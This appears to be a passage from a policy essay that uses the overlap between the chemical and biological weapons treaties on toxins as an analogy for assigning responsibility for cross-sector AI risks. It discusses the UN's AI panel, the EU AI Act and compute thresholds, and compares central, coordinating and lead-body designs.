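*AI Convergence*, from the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that policy experts have usually studied each technology in isolation, and that this no longer works because AI can amplify the dangers of other technologies. It covers chemical and biological weapons together but does not mention that toxins fall under two treaties.

Vestergaard (2025), of the Stimson Center in Washington, comes closer in *A Critical Juncture*, a paper the Canadian government commissioned for experts on weapons of mass destruction. Vestergaard notes that synthetic biology blurs the line between chemical and biological weapons, and asks international organisations to provide places where different sectors can discuss new technology. But Vestergaard treats the blurring as one more problem that new technology causes, not as a precedent for AI.

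Other researchers draw different lessons for AI from the two treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security arrangements, including the OPCW and the BWC. It concluded that verification is essential, since inspections have been vital to the OPCW while the BWC failed to detect the Soviet weapons programme. It treats the two treaties as separate cases and does not include the overlap between them in its five main lessons. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends biological weapons as a better model for AI than nuclear ones, but the lesson it draws is that governments should concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour.

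Nuclear weapons have received far more attention in AI governance research than chemical and biological weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

### The argument in four steps

Perry Robinson's reasoning and the general warnings about isolated technologies together suggest an argument:

1. General-purpose AI affects many fields.
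2. Governments divide their rules, and the bodies that apply them, by field or purpose.
3. Where the responsibilities of two bodies meet, each can leave a risk to the other.
4. Some body should therefore hold responsibility for risks that cross fields.

AI affects many fields. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and other experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reports that about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. People ask the same systems for medical advice and for help with office work, though a mistake can do far more harm in medicine.

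Governments also divide their rules, but that alone proves little because most divisions of labour do no harm. The argument depends on whether bodies actually leave risks for one another to handle, and the UN and the European Union are useful cases for testing this.

### Civilian and military AI at the UN

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes "a clear separation" within the UN between military and civilian AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set out the terms for both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments, companies and others discuss AI policy. The resolution restricts both to "the non-military domain". All 193 UN members were invited to the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)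 describes the session as one of several AI summits within about six weeks.

The panel published its first report that month. The panel interpreted the restriction as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain, though the report also warns that AI may let novices misuse biotechnology. Under this interpretation, the panel can study whether a chatbot would help a lone attacker make a toxin, but not whether it would help an army do the same.

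The General Assembly handles military AI separately. In 2025 the UN secretary-general reported on the subject, using submissions from 31 governments and other organisations. The governments identified 11 priorities for future talks, such as compliance with the laws of war and the handling of data. Neither chemical nor biological weapons are mentioned in Bruun and colleagues' list of these priorities.

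A government that used AI to develop a toxin weapon would thus fall outside the panel's remit and receive little attention in the military talks. This is the closest AI parallel to the toxin gap, but the cause differs from the one Perry Robinson suspected. He described officials who could choose to give up a responsibility, whereas the panel's scientists worked within a limit that governments had already set.

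The weapon itself would also still fall under the BWC and the CWC. But there is no advice from AI scientists on how much their models would help a state. This loss is probably modest, because testing whether a model can design a toxin gives much the same result whoever wants the toxin. There is still some loss, because a state already has laboratories and trained staff, so it would need help with different tasks than a novice would.

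Governments have handled autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, somewhat better. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group concentrates on the laws of war, so it gives little attention to police use of such weapons. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of General Assembly consultations in New York. Many participants welcomed the chance to discuss policing and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

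In this case governments noticed what one forum was leaving out and raised it in another, which counts against the idea that shared risks are overlooked when responsibility is split between bodies. But the New York talks achieved little, as the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution only encouraged more exchanges.

### How the EU handled models with no single use

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. A system for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach fits general-purpose models badly because their developers could say that any danger depended on what customers did with the model, and many customers would lack the access or skill to check the model themselves.

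Legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. Developers of these models now have duties of their own, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which includes the risk of making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. It tells developers of the riskiest models to assess four dangers by default:

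- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which people can no longer control, change or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation

By January 2026 most major AI companies had signed the code. Meta had refused, xAI had accepted only the safety chapter, and no Chinese company had signed. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act if it offers its models in the EU.

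The AI Act excludes systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes, but it applies if a company sells the same system for both military and civilian purposes. The EU has therefore decided in advance that civilian regulators remain responsible where the two areas overlap. Perry Robinson feared that nobody was taking this responsibility for toxins. The Commission has also made defence one of 11 priority sectors for AI adoption, so the EU now promotes both civilian and military AI, although the Act still doesn't cover purely military systems.

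The EU's experience is the best support for the four-step argument. Rules based on use did leave a gap, and legislators filled it by making a specific office responsible for the models. They did not need to merge the regulators of medicine, banking and other fields, which still oversee the use of AI in those fields.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Two treaties ban toxin weapons, whereas many AI risks have no binding international rule. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024. According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, the treaty exempts national security and gives private companies a way to avoid its obligations. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect. These are gaps in the law itself, so better coordination in enforcing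 existing rules would not close them.

The comparison works better for chemical and biological weapons developed with AI's help. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* confirms that the two treaties already ban these weapons. The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) warns that AI may test the bans by helping to merge biotechnology and chemistry with other new technologies. The rules for these weapons exist, and the weakness is in carrying them out, as with toxins. For manipulation or loss of control, a body with wide responsibility might notice that a rule was missing, as EU legislators did, but governments would still have to agree on one.

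A more damaging objection is that overlap may not be the main reason toxins escape scrutiny. Only the BWC covers poliovirus, and nobody inspects for that either. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that states included monitoring in the CWC but not the BWC because they thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield. If that is right, merging the treaties would make one set of officials responsible for agents that governments still did not want inspected.

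International governance of AI faces similar reluctance. In September 2025, the United States told the Security Council that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments, and the next day it stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue. Giving a new body a broad remit would not be enough to overcome that opposition.

This objection is largely right, and it leaves only the point that clear responsibility makes inaction easier to see. When the OPCW's scientific advice on "synthesis" led to no change, outsiders could tell that the member states had failed to act. If two bodies could each say the matter belonged to the other, outsiders would find it harder to know whom to press.

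Toxins and bioregulators lie on the border between chemistry and biology, whereas people can use AI in any science. Responsibilities for AI could therefore overlap in many more places. But regulators also have an advantage with AI, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, while no company supplies most of the world's toxins. A regulator can deal with risks in several fields by checking one model before its release.

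It is uncertain how long the advantage will last. The European Leadership Network welcomed the concentration of the market in a few large companies, whereas the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries. These descriptions can both be true, because a few companies make the most capable models and many others are close behind. Once a developer publishes a model for download, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it, so checks at the source become much less effective.

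The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. Hatz found that researchers often learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI resembles a nuclear weapon, because working out why a policy would not transfer is itself informative. The toxin case likewise suggests that covering something with two rules does not guarantee that it will be scrutinized, even if the remedy for AI has to be different.

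### Whether a ban based on purpose could work

The CWC's general purpose criterion covers even useful chemicals such as chlorine when the holder intends them as weapons. So an essay from the Hoover Institution is not quite right about the CWC when it contrasts AI with chemical agents, "which could be clearly identified and banned". AI's many legitimate uses do not rule out a similar ban based on purpose. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some purposes, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whatever technique the system uses.

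The difficulty is finding evidence of purpose. An implausibly large quantity of a toxin can suggest that its owner wants a weapon. A general-purpose model offers no comparable clue, because one copy can serve millions of people with different aims and making another costs almost nothing. A developer's statement that the model was for legitimate uses would usually be true, even if some customers were using it to plan an attack.

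A purpose-based ban could still cover those customers, as the weapons treaties already do if the customers are trying to make a banned weapon. It could also cover a model built mainly to design poisons. But it would do little about a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities if its developer means no harm.

Computing power is one possible substitute for quantity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the computing power available for training AI, instead of relying on rules about use. It cites the CWC, among other agreements, as a precedent for combining legal limits with verification. The EU already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations.

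Computing power can be measured, and large data centres are hard to hide. But the amount used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and it doesn't show how anyone intends to use it. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so fixed thresholds go out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can revise the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval, which should make it easier to update than the CWC's schedules.

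Such thresholds resemble the schedules more than the general purpose criterion, because they help regulators decide where to look first but do not define everything that is dangerous. They could also fail as Trapp described for toxins, which fall below limits meant for bulk chemicals. A small model that specialises in protein design might need far less computing power than a large chatbot and still be more useful for designing a toxin. A workable system would probably need both a ban on harmful purposes and duties for developers based on tests of what their models can do.

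### Three ways to assign responsibility

One option is a central body for AI. Trager wants well-funded, permanent international bodies to monitor new technologies and propose responses, so that governments don't have to start over with each invention. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a framework convention as a legal route to broader governance. In such a treaty, states first agree on general commitments and can add detailed rules later.

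Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a central institution could save effort and carry more political weight, and might stop governments from picking whichever forum suits them. But it could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might keep important countries from joining. They warned that locking in a bad design could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. A single body would also give powerful states and companies one place to apply pressure.

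Current politics make a strong central body unlikely soon. The United States opposes centralised control, and China has proposed a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The UN's scientific panel is global, but it gives no policy instructions and cannot study military AI.

A coordinator would leave existing bodies in charge and help them work together. Vestergaard suggests something close to this, and it is consistent with the European Leadership Network's view that measures on AI must fit the separate rules for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It would be cheap and could start quickly. However, a coordinator could arrange a meeting on a neglected risk but could not make anyone deal with it. OPCW and BWC specialists already meet, but AI-designed toxins have still received little study.

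Governments could instead name one existing body as the lead for each shared risk. The lead would have to report on the risk regularly, and other bodies would have to help. As with a shared national office for the two weapons treaties, everyone would know who was responsible. This arrangement would work less well for risks that no existing body is equipped to handle.

The table applies the three designs to three risks.

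| Design | AI-designed toxins | Autonomous weapons in policing | Loss of control of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | Could test models, but would need the OPCW's chemists | Could consider war and policing together, if states let it discuss weapons | The best fit, because no established treaty body specialises in this |
| Coordinator | Could arrange a joint study by OPCW and BWC experts | Could connect the Geneva talks with human rights bodies | Would have few international bodies to coordinate |
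| Named lead | The OPCW is the obvious choice | Governments would have to choose between arms control and human rights bodies | No obvious candidate |

Naming the OPCW as the lead body looks like the best option for AI-designed toxins. The OPCW already has scientists, laboratories and a firm legal basis for working on toxins, so governments would not have to create a new organisation. They would have to give it a clearer task, because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The case for a new body is stronger for loss of control, but the toxin gap offers little guidance there. With toxins, the concern is that two existing bodies might each leave the risk to the other, which is not the problem with loss of control.
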